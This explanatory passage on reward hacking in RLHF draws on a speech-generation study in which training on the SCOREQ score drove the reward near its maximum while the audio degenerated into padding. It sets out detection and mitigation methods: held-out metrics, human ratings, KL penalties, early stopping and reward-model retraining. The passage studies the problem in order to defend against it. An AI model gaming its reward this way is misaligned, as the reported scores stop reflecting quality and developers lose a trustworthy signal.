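Speech research shows how well held-out scores work in practice. In *The Limits of Reference-Free Speech Quality Metrics as Evaluators and Rewards*, Asonitis, Zuluaga Gomez and colleagues (2026) trained a speech generator with a policy gradient, using one automatic quality score at a time as the reward. They evaluated it with UTMOS, which no run used as its reward, and with Elo ratings computed from 300 pairwise comparisons by 30 listeners.

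| Reward | Change in the reward | Held-out UTMOS | Listeners' Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 4.51 | 2098 ± 101 |
| SCOREQ | +4.52 | 1.26 | 1675 ± 115 |
| SQUIM-PESQ | +0.26 | 3.54 | 2008 ± 98 |
| UTMOSv2 | +0.46 | 4.30 | 1915 ± 109 |
| Average of three signals | +0.09 | 4.56 | 2125 ± 95 |

Training on SCOREQ brought that score close to its maximum while the audio degenerated into padding, a failure that the held-out score, UTMOS, revealed. UTMOS was less reliable for smaller changes. Training on SQUIM-PESQ lowered UTMOS almost five times as much as training on UTMOSv2 did, but it lowered the listeners' rating only half as much. The wide intervals make the comparison of listeners' ratings uncertain. The averaged reward, which combined word error rate with two quality scores, kept speech quality at its original level without clearly improving it.

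Human ratings have limits too. On clean commercial speech, Asonitis and colleagues split the 15 listeners for each pair into random halves, and the two majorities agreed only 53% of the time. Detecting a small preference therefore takes many ratings. With 80% power, it takes about 190 independent comparisons to detect a 60% preference and about 780 to detect a 55% one. If 1% of responses fail badly, a sample of 50 contains no failures 60% of the time. Asking separate questions also helps. RRPO's listeners might have missed the loss of naturalness if they had given only one overall rating.

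A plot of reward against KL needs a second curve that shows quality as judged by people or a held-out model, because the reward curve alone can hide a decline. In the table for the flawed three-token reward, the reward model's score keeps rising with KL even though quality peaks at a KL of 0.2.

The KL penalty slows exploitation but doesn't guarantee a good result. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports that language models trained without it often produce nonsensical text. Even so, *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that some recent work omits it. When Asonitis and colleagues added a penalty with β = 0.1 to the SCOREQ run, UTMOS still fell to 1.23.

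Under the optimal policy, a flaw that adds 1.4 points to a response's score multiplies the response's odds against other responses by exp(1.4/β). This factor is about 16 at β = 0.5 and 1.2 million at β = 0.1, so a small β can make the penalty too weak.

If the held-out score or the human ratings fall while the reward rises, the developer can return to the checkpoint before the fall. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) points out that stopping early avoids the collapse but does not remove its cause. Further training with the same reward model would probably exploit the same flaw. Before resuming, the developer can collect the bad responses that the reward model scored highly, have people compare them with ordinary ones, and add these comparisons to the reward model's training data.
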